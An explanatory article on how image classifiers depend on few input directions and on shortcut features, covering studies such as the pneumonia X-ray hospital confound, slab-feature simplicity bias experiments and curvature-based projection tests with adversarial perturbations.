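# Whether Image Classifiers Rely on Low-Dimensional Input Subspaces and Shortcut Features

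## What it means for a classifier to ignore a direction or rely on a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. A network can label new photographs correctly without anyone knowing what in the photographs its answers depend on. Some experiments on this problem measure how many independent properties of the input affect the answer. Others test whether the answer depends on the property people intended, such as the bird rather than the lake behind it.

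### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and is stored as 3,072 values, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. Such a list is called a vector and can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The same rules apply to lists of three numbers, which are possible to picture.

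An image with three pixels can be written as a list of their brightnesses, such as (4, 2, 5). A *direction* is a fixed pattern of changes that can be added to any input in any amount. For example, the direction (1, 1, 0) brightens the first two pixels equally and leaves the third alone, so adding it twice to this image gives (6, 4, 5). A *subspace* is everything that can be built by combining a chosen set of directions, and its *dimension* is the smallest number of directions needed to build it. The multiples of (1, 1, 0) form a line, which has dimension one. Combining (1, 1, 0) with (0, 0, 1) gives a plane, which has dimension two.

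The *projection* of an input is the part of it that lies in a given subspace. Projecting the image (4, 2, 5) onto the direction (1, 1, 0) starts with their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, which is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. The dot product of (1, 1, 0) with itself is 2, so the projection is 6/2 = 3 times (1, 1, 0), or (3, 3, 0). Subtracting the projection from the image leaves (1, −1, 5), which is at right angles to (1, 1, 0) because their dot product is zero. All the vectors at right angles to a subspace make up its *orthogonal complement*, which here has two dimensions.

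Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" when its first two pixels add up to more than 5, and "dark" otherwise. The image (4, 2, 5) is bright. Replacing its remainder with another vector from the orthogonal complement, such as (−2, 2, 90), gives (1, 5, 90), which looks nothing like the original but is still bright. Keeping the remainder and shrinking the projection to (2, 2, 0) gives (3, 1, 5), which is dark. The projection alone determines the label. The classifier *ignores* every direction in the complement, because adding any amount of it to any input never changes the label. This is the strictest form of low-dimensional dependence. Experiments on real networks use a looser version in which the projection nearly determines the label.

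A classifier can ignore a direction without ignoring any pixel. For example, a rule that classifies CIFAR-10 images by average brightness uses all 3,072 input values but depends on only one direction, the one that raises every value equally.

### The baseline for counting directions

A count of directions needs a baseline, but the number of input dimensions is a misleading one because even the simplest serious classifier ignores almost all input directions.

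That classifier is linear. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, introduces it with a table of weights that has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, one row for each CIFAR-10 class. Write w₁ for the first row, w₂ for the second, and so on. The score of class i is the dot product of wᵢ with the image x, plus a constant bᵢ, and the class with the highest score wins. Class i therefore beats class j exactly when

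(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0.

The predicted class depends only on differences between rows. With K classes, every such difference can be built from the K − 1 differences that involve the last class, because wᵢ − wⱼ = (wᵢ − w_K) − (wⱼ − w_K). The prediction therefore depends only on the image's projection onto a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions. This is at most 9 of the 3,072 input dimensions for CIFAR-10, and at most one for a two-class problem, regardless of image resolution.

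If an experiment compares the raw scores, or *logits*, instead of only the final labels, the limit rises from K − 1 directions to K, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the logits but not the label. Softmax, the usual conversion into probabilities, cancels any such shift, so the limit for probabilities is again K − 1.

The number of classes does not limit how many input directions a neural network can depend on. For example, a two-class rule that answers "inside" when the squares of three pixel values add up to less than 50 depends on three directions, while a linear two-class rule can depend on only one. It would therefore be surprising if a ten-class network depended on only 15 directions, because a ten-class linear classifier can already depend on 9.

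A small count is not necessarily a fault either, because a good classifier should ignore a lot, including camera noise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that an object recogniser should be indifferent to a shift in the object's position, and reserves the term "excessive invariance" for harmful indifference. In the three-pixel example, the classifier is right to ignore the third pixel if it holds noise. But if that pixel also separates bright scenes from dark ones, even when the first two pixels mislead, the classifier is ignoring a direction that contains useful evidence and will make errors it could have avoided.

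### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Directions are patterns of numbers, but people usually want to know about features they can name. A *core feature* is a property that defines the class, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A *spurious feature* correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define the class, such as water in photographs of ducks. A *shortcut* is a decision rule based on a spurious feature that works on the training data but fails when the correlation changes. Usage in the field is looser, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that researchers largely treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms.

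Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images indicates that shape is the right rule; people decide that. No amount of testing on images with the same layout would have shown which rule the network had learned.

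Knowing how many directions a classifier depends on is therefore different from knowing which feature it uses. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, where the first records something about the bird and the second something about the background. A rule that uses only the first number depends on one direction. So does a rule that uses only the second, and so does a rule that adds the two, which mixes bird and background. Knowing the feature doesn't tell us the number of directions either. A network that relies on water might need one direction, for overall blueness, or hundreds, for ripples that can appear anywhere in the image.

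### The hospital in the X-ray

Much of the worry about shortcuts came from cases outside the laboratory, including a well-documented one in pneumonia detection. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

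At the two training sites, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH carried the pneumonia label. A rule that uses only an X-ray's site of origin therefore scores 0.861 on the pooled images. Within a single site, where that rule cannot tell images apart, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably have done little to hide the X-ray's origin, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

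This shows that the information was available. To test whether pneumonia networks use it, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how the disease was distributed between the sites. With pneumonia in 5% of X-rays at both sites, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four training sets with unequal pneumonia rates led to a higher score on the pooled hospitals and a lower one in Indiana.

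### Encoding a feature and relying on it

The two X-ray experiments differ in whether they test what a network *encodes* or what it *relies on*, a distinction that matters for nearly every test of this kind. A network encodes a feature if one can read the feature from the network's internal values, and it relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the network's answer.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) proves in two lines that being able to read a quantity from a network's internal values does not imply that the network uses it. Suppose those values are two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the network's answer is the sign of Z. Anyone can read M perfectly, but changing M never alters the answer.

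In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, with its weights still at their random starting values. The test images were large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier fitted to the network's internal values identified the large letter and the small one each more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. Because the network had not been trained, its encoding of the letters cannot be a sign of what it had learned to use.

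Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found the same gap in trained chest X-ray models. They varied how strongly networks that detect fluid around the lungs encode the patient's age, then compared networks from which age could be predicted about equally well, with a typical error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. When the training data balanced the ages of sick and healthy patients, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age. When sick patients were about 11 years older, it differed by 47%. This evidence about reliance is indirect, because the study measured uneven performance across ages rather than the effect of changing a patient's apparent age. Age is also hard to call spurious, because older people do get some diseases more often.

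Direct edits to medical images have since become practical. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a healthy chest X-ray while largely preserving the rest of the anatomy. Every model tested then changed its predictions for other diseases too, including foundation models, which are trained on very large collections to serve many tasks. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs shifted the prediction for hernia. Some of the shift may be legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart when prompted for something else. Even so, shortcuts clearly remain a problem in X-ray models newer than the networks of 2018.

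### Why the easy feature often wins

*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network to minimise its average error over the training set. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes a tendency of ERM-trained models to learn spurious correlations. The average error does not depend on why an answer is correct. If grass predicts "cow" correctly in 95% of the training photographs, a grass detector has an error of 5%, so by this measure it is as good as a cow detector that is wrong equally often.

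*Simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to use simple features even when more complex ones are also predictive, often determines which features a classifier relies on. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates nearly all of them but fails on polar bears. Shape would separate almost all of them, but a rule based on shape is harder to write down. "Simple" has no agreed definition. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, including how rapidly a learned function varies and whether a network learns coarse patterns before fine ones.

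Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N training examples, a rule costs

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. Some invented figures show how it works. Let a background rule have L = 100 and D = 0.5, and a bird rule L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. With 1,000 images the background rule costs 600 bits and the bird rule 1,200, so the shortcut wins. The costs meet at 2,500 images, and beyond that the bird rule is cheaper. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with a misleading colour, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

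More data can also do harm when an unreliable cue is complicated but highly predictive, such as a set of watermarks that a network must memorise. Simplicity bias keeps the network from learning such a cue when the dataset is small, but that protection is lost when the dataset is large. If the background predicts the label as well as the bird does throughout the training set, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two values of D are equal and the network learns the simpler rule at every N.

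Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, with both colours indicating the label. Enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more than the statistically best rule would, even when the circle was less predictive than the square. Size may also partly explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, Hermann and colleagues found the background more available than the bird.

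Predictivity and availability cannot always be cleanly separated. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label. Determining which of the two drives a network's choice requires data in which the experimenter controls both, which ordinary photographs do not allow.

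## Training on artificial data whose features differ in complexity

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which each example contains several features that differ in how complicated a rule a classifier needs to use them. In most of the datasets, any one of these features is enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks trained on these data used the simplest feature and ignored the others.

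### Slabs and stacked images

The simple feature is a number that lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. Each complex feature is also a single number, but the classes alternate along it in separate intervals, called *slabs*. In a three-slab feature, one class occupies the middle slab and the other occupies the two outer ones, so a classifier needs two thresholds. It needs four for a five-slab feature and six for a seven-slab feature.

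Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to achieve the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. When the feature is a single number, each threshold counts as one piece.

One dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Another has one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, which tests whether networks prefer the simpler feature even when it isn't linear. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers in each input, so each feature becomes a direction in the input instead of a single entry. A network that uses only the linear feature depends on one direction out of 50, as a two-class linear classifier would.

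The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, places a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class shows a zero above a car, and the other shows a one above a truck. The digit is meant to be the simple feature and the photograph the complex one. This ranking is by analogy, since Shah and colleagues do not report how many linear pieces are needed to tell cars from trucks.

### The shuffling test

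To find out what a trained network relies on, Shah and colleagues replace one feature in each test example with the same feature from a randomly chosen example, leaving the label and all other features unchanged. In the stacked images, a car that was under a zero may end up under a one, but the correct answer is still the car's class. Because the shuffled feature now carries no information about the label, accuracy falls to chance if the network relies on that feature alone and stays the same if the network ignores it. They also run the reverse test, leaving that feature in place and shuffling all the others.

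The second half needs to shuffle all the other features together. If it shuffled only one of 49 complex features, a network that used all of them could still classify accurately with the remaining 48, and would wrongly appear to ignore the shuffled one.

The main metric is AUC, which here means the area under the precision-recall curve, unlike in the pneumonia study. Precision is the share of examples the classifier labels positive that are actually positive, and recall is the share of all positives that it finds. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off score for labelling an example positive is lowered. The area under it is 1.0 when some cut-off separates the classes perfectly, and about 0.5 for random scores when the classes are equally large.

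| Data (simple feature / complex features) | Network | AUC, simple feature shuffled | AUC, complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / five-slab | Fully connected, 1 and 2 layers | 0.50, 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Linear / five-slab | Convolutional, 1 and 2 layers | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear / five-slab | Recurrent (GRU), 1 and 2 layers | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab / seven-slab | All three types | 0.50 | 1.00 |
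| Digit / photograph | MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Digit / photograph | GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Digit / photograph | ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit / photograph | DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Networks still relied on the simple feature when complex features outnumbered it. Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units on one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Its AUC stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex features and dropped to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple one. In the smaller datasets, they also found that shuffling the complex features hardly changed the logits, so the networks remained about as confident even though most of the features no longer supported their answer.

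The networks could learn the complex features. Trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature, they reached 100% accuracy on the slabs, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

### Why the slabs lose

Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, and the proof shows what causes the preference. In their simplified data, the first input is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative. The second input is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for every negative example and randomly +1 or −1 for each positive one. The remaining inputs are noise.

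Training adjusts each weight to reduce the error. For a given hidden unit, every example that activates it pushes the weight on the first input in the same direction, so this weight grows steadily. Positive examples push the second weight in opposite directions depending on whether their second input is +1 or −1, and these pushes cancel unless the unit already responds more to one kind than the other. The second weight therefore grows roughly in proportion to its own size, which is tiny at the start. By the time the test error is close to zero, the first weight is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem covers only a fixed number of early steps, not longer training.

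Shah and colleagues tested whether changes to the training procedure would alter the preference. They tried three optimisers, which are rules for turning errors into weight changes: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp. They also varied the activation function, the size of the starting weights, and two common safeguards against overfitting, dropout and weight decay. None of these changes made the networks use the complex features. Starting from a network that already used seven-slab features helped somewhat, as the final network used both those and the linear feature. But when training began from weights halfway between that network and a random one, the final network relied on the linear feature alone.

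The preference can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In one experiment, the linear feature was ambiguous for 10% of examples, so a rule based on it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the 49 seven-slab features was enough for 100%. Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of training settings for each of six fully connected networks. The best versions reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data, which fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a seven-slab feature.

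### Robustness, ensembles and adversarial training

A network that relies on one feature is much easier to fool than one that uses all 50, because an attacker has to alter only that feature to change its answer. Shah and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns of small changes that flip a network's answers on many inputs. On the data with one linear feature, 99.6% of the pattern's size was in that feature. For DenseNet-121 on the stacked images, 99.3% was in the digit. Different types of network trained on the slab data had nearly the same pattern, which fits the common observation that an attack designed for one model often works on another.

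Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, helped only when there were several equally simple features. One dataset had only five-slab features and few enough examples that single networks scored about 75%. Different networks relied on different features, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 points. In a second dataset, one noisy linear feature allowed 75% accuracy and the seven-slab features allowed 100%. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% because every network used the linear feature and failed on the same examples.

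Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, also helped only partly. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab features. A classifier using all 20 features could withstand changes of size 0.62, and one using only the five-slab features could withstand 0.30. The trained networks withstood changes of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab features, but still ignored the seven-slab ones. When the changes used in training exceeded 0.30, the networks needed both kinds of feature, but training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

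On the stacked images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks still ignored the photograph. However, their table lists an accuracy of about 50% after shuffling the photographs, which would mean that the networks relied on them. The column is probably mislabelled, since it lists the same figure for the ordinary networks, which other tests found to ignore the photograph.

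### From slabs to photographs

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to other datasets, and there are good reasons for caution. Their features are independent of one another within each class, an assumption also used in a theorem discussed later with the feature-swapping experiments. In real photographs, features tend to occur together. A duck's shape, its posture and the ripples around it are all related, so learning one may help a network learn another, and shuffling one without disturbing the rest is hard.

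The other large difference is that the simple feature in most of these datasets always predicts the label correctly, while backgrounds in photographs are rarely that reliable. Once a network has learned the simple feature, it has almost no errors left to correct, so further training does little to make it learn other features.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, relaxed this condition by training networks on stacked images in which the digit matched the label only 95% of the time. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature, such as cars under a one, where the model does worst. Networks trained with SGD scored 0.8%, so a 5% rate of exceptions did almost nothing to make them rely on the photograph. But these networks did encode the photograph, since worst-group accuracy rose to 71% when Vasudeva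 and colleagues refitted only the last layer on balanced data, a method covered in a later section. The shuffling test would not detect this encoding, because it measures only which features a network relies on.

Adam did better than SGD, with 14.2% before refitting and 84.7% after. Shah and colleagues had found no difference between the optimisers, but their data had a simple feature that predicted the label perfectly. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weak but consistent gradient from a complex feature can move the weights about as fast as a strong gradient from a simple one. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, on a smoothed version of the three-slab data, plain gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified Adam learns a bent one that uses both features.

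### When networks learn more than the shortcut

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked how networks learn both features during training. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some of the entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a simpler function of other entries and equals the label with probability λ. In one version, each feature is a parity, the product of its chosen entries, and a parity of more entries takes longer to learn. The networks received fresh examples throughout, so they could not memorise the cases where the spurious feature differs from the label.

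The models eventually learned the core feature, even at λ = 0.99, but they learned it later when the spurious feature was simpler or more reliable. The delay was modest until λ reached about 0.8 and then grew steeply.

A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, and the rest has learned nothing yet. The network then gives probability λ to the answer that the spurious feature suggests. The pull on the weights from each example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. This is 1 − λ for the majority of examples, where the spurious feature is right, and λ for the minority, where it is wrong. Weighting each by how common it is gives

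λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a spurious correlation, the network would start by guessing, and the learning signal for the core feature would be 1/2. The spurious feature therefore multiplies this signal by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95, 0.04 at 0.99 and zero at 1. In the noise-free datasets of Shah and colleagues, λ is 1, so the signal for the complex features dies away as the network becomes confident. Some signal remained in their noisy dataset, but the networks still did not learn the slabs, probably because the training set was finite and they could memorise the exceptions.

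The calculation assumes that the network has already split into two parts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network from its random start without that assumption. The core feature is whether two input coordinates differ, and the spurious feature is a single coordinate. If the share of examples that break the spurious correlation shrinks fast enough as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy approaches 0% on those examples and 100% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the core feature if it were the only one. For a fixed share, the paper has only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature.

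In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, a network that had learned the core feature kept encoding the spurious one when λ was high, and lost it gradually when λ was about 0.6. Largely separate units handled the two features. In a network trained on stacked images, 86 units in the last layer mattered for recognising the photograph and 81 for the digit, with only 5 in common. Networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were much less affected by the digit than networks that started from random weights, which is another reason not to apply the slab results directly to classifiers built on pretrained networks.

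Randomness in training also affects how much networks rely on simple features. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour before the digit. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, while computing each weight change from a smaller batch of examples made them rely on it less.

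### Whether weight decay ends the reliance

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this is what eventually moves a network off a shortcut. Their theory concerns the network's norm, here the sum of its squared weights, which they write as V. Suppose that two sets of weights both fit the training data, and that the one using the shortcut has the larger norm. Once a network has reached the shortcut solution, its errors no longer push the weights anywhere, and only weight decay acts. The norm then shrinks by a constant fraction per step, so the time it takes to reach the lower level is proportional to

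(1 / ηw) × log(V_shortcut / V_core),

where η is the learning rate and w the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay should double the delay. Very weak decay should leave the network on the shortcut, and very strong decay should keep it from learning at all.

The argument has a gap, because a smaller norm doesn't imply a different feature. For example, halving all the weights of a simple ReLU network without bias terms leaves every predicted label the same. Truong and Truong also contradict themselves on the key assumption. They define the shortcut solution as the one with the larger norm, but they assume it has the smaller norm when they explain why training reaches it first.

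Their main experiment puts a coloured border around CIFAR-10 images and then tests the networks on images without borders. With weight decay fixed at 0.1, a small convolutional network scored 78.2% when the border colour matched the class in half of the training images, 74.8% at a match rate of 80%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2% (about chance) at 100%. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' claim that exceptions to the shortcut allow a network to learn something else.

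The evidence on weight decay is much weaker. At a match rate of 95%, the small network was most accurate with weak decay (58% to 69%, against 55% to 58% for intermediate and 26% to 44% for strong decay). A larger network, ResNet-18, was most accurate with intermediate decay (78.1%, against 73.9% for weak and 74.7% for strong decay). But when Truong and Truong replaced its batch normalisation, a step that rescales internal values, with a variant, group normalisation, accuracy was only 50.5%, although the norm fell from its peak by about the same proportion. The predicted relation between weight decay and delay also did not hold on these images.

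They also found no benefit from increasing weight decay on two more natural datasets. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to detect smiles, with blond hair as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.0%, as weight decay increased, but with accuracy that high, there was little shortcut reliance to remove. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting. These runs are a poor test of whether weight decay can end reliance on the background, because the network was small and trained from random weights, and Qiu and colleagues found that even a ResNet-50 trained from random weights fails to learn to recognize the birds.

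## Projecting images onto the directions a network responds to

Shah and colleagues could shuffle features because they had built them into their data. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary photographs, so researchers have also started with the trained network. They find the input directions it responds to, remove everything else from the images, and measure how much accuracy is left. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) ran this test on several networks.

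### Curved and flat directions

The *decision boundary* between two classes is the set of inputs for which a network scores both classes equally. It can curve along some directions and be flat along others, like the surface of a pipe, which curves around its circumference but runs straight along its length.

Suppose a classifier of four-pixel images answers "outside" when the squares of the first three pixels add up to more than 50, and "inside" otherwise. Its boundary is where

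D = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − 50

equals zero. The second derivatives of D measure how fast its slopes change, and the table that holds them is the *Hessian matrix*. Here it has 2, 2, 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The *eigenvectors* of such a matrix are the directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning them, and the *eigenvalue* of each is the stretching factor. The first three pixels have eigenvalue 2. The fourth pixel, which the classifier ignores, has eigenvalue 0.

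Jetley and colleagues apply the same idea to networks, with a procedure adapted from *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017):

1. Choose a target class, such as "frog", and take the images that the network puts in other classes.
2. Move each image to its nearest boundary with the target class. They use DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and takes the shortest step across.
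3. At that point, compute the Hessian of the target class's score minus the score of the image's original class.
4. Average these Hessians over all the images and find the eigenvectors of the average.

Eigenvectors with large positive or negative eigenvalues are the curved directions, and those with eigenvalues near zero are the flat ones. The procedure is repeated for every class, giving each its own list of eigenvectors.

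For CIFAR-10, a Hessian has more than nine million entries. Jetley and colleagues avoid storing the average Hessian by comparing gradients at points a short distance apart. Networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Comparing gradients also avoids this problem, because it measures the curvature of a smoothed version of the network.

Averaging over images only makes sense if the boundary curves along the same directions near different images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) had already found that it does. Near natural images, the boundary was almost flat along the large majority of directions, and the few directions along which it curved were the same even near images not used to find them. The directions of greatest curvature looked like small striped patches.

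### Moving images along one direction

Jetley and colleagues first added increasing amounts of a single direction to many test images and recorded each class's score (logit). Adding or subtracting a class's most positively curved direction raised that class's score until it exceeded all the others. The most negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class. Flat directions had almost no effect on the scores, even over a wide range of amounts.

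One example is Network-in-Network, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made the network label it a frog. As the amount of this pattern varied, the frog score followed a curve of nearly the same shape for most images, shifted up or down. The score is therefore roughly a sum of two parts, one that depends on the amount of the pattern and one that depends on the rest of the image. This explains why a single pattern can make a network misclassify many images.

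Adding a pattern and subtracting it have similar effects, perhaps because a useful detector often has to ignore which side of an edge is darker. For example, a bird detector has to recognize both a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky.

Flat directions hardly matter to these networks, but this is an empirical finding and does not follow from geometry. The "bright" classifier from the introduction, which checks whether two pixels add up to more than 5, has a flat boundary. All its second derivatives are zero, so the procedure would find no directions, even though the classifier depends on the direction (1, 1, 0). The method works on trained networks because, as Jetley and colleagues observed, the directions with strong curvature are also the ones along which the scores change steeply.

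### Accuracy on projected images

The main test keeps d directions per class and projects every image onto the subspace that all these directions span. It replaces the component of each image outside that subspace with the average image's component. Jetley and colleagues ran the test on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared keeping the most positively curved directions, the most negatively curved, both together, and the flattest. They raised d until the subspace filled the input space.

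The accuracies appear only as curves, without a table. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the network's classifications, and it made little difference whether the curvature was positive or negative. Accuracy was far lower with the flattest directions. Training and test accuracy were nearly identical over the most curved directions and diverged only as less curved ones were added. The responses that make these networks vulnerable therefore generalise well, and the overfitting occurs in the less curved directions.

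The number of directions these networks depend on is "relatively small" compared with the 3,072 in a CIFAR image, but not compared with a linear classifier, which depends on at most 9 directions on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. Because d counts directions per class, even d = 1 allows up to 10 directions on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* also found that the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary near natural images approximately span a subspace whose dimension is typically larger than the number of classes.

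### The same directions mislead the network

Jetley and colleagues then projected adversarial perturbations onto the same subspaces. They used DeepFool, universal perturbations and the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of each perturbation. When they restricted DeepFool to a subspace, small changes were enough to fool the network if images projected onto that subspace were still recognisable. Otherwise, the changes had to be large.

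This counts against defences that discard directions. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) proposed one such defence, on the grounds that compression moves an altered image back towards the space of ordinary compressed photographs. Jetley and colleagues tested a similar defence for AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet images. They shrank each image from 227 pixels a side and enlarged it again before classification. They computed the perturbations for the network without this resizing step and multiplied them by a factor f. The fooling rate is the percentage of images whose predicted label changes.

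| Side after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | Fooling rate, f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 51.75 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

At f = 1, shrinking images to 200 pixels stops two thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by two points. But DeepFool's perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so losing even a little of one can undo the attack. Multiplying the perturbations by five restores most of their effect, and they still average only about 1.2% of the length of an image vector, up from about 0.24%.

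An attacker who knows about the resizing doesn't need the extra strength. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to the directions that the resizing preserves, it was as effective as before.

If a network's weights are fixed, a defence that removes directions it uses therefore lowers accuracy and leaves the network vulnerable along the directions that remain. Different training can change how a network responds, so this doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness always conflict. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between correctly classified test images.

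### From second derivatives to gradients

Since the curved directions are also the steep ones, Jetley and colleagues suggested a simpler method that needs no Hessians. The gradient of a class score lists its slope with respect to every input value. The method computes this gradient for N images and stacks the resulting vectors, g₁ to g_N, as the rows of a matrix G. A *singular value decomposition* writes G as USVᵀ, where S is diagonal, the columns of U and of V are perpendicular vectors of length one, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The columns of V are directions in the input space, ordered by how strongly the gradients point along them.

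The same directions come out of the *average gradient outer product*, a matrix A that has become a standard tool for this purpose:

A = (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g_N g_Nᵀ) / N = GᵀG / N

GᵀG / N = VSUᵀUSVᵀ / N = V(S²/N)Vᵀ

The second line uses UᵀU = I, which holds because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length one. The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of A, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by N.

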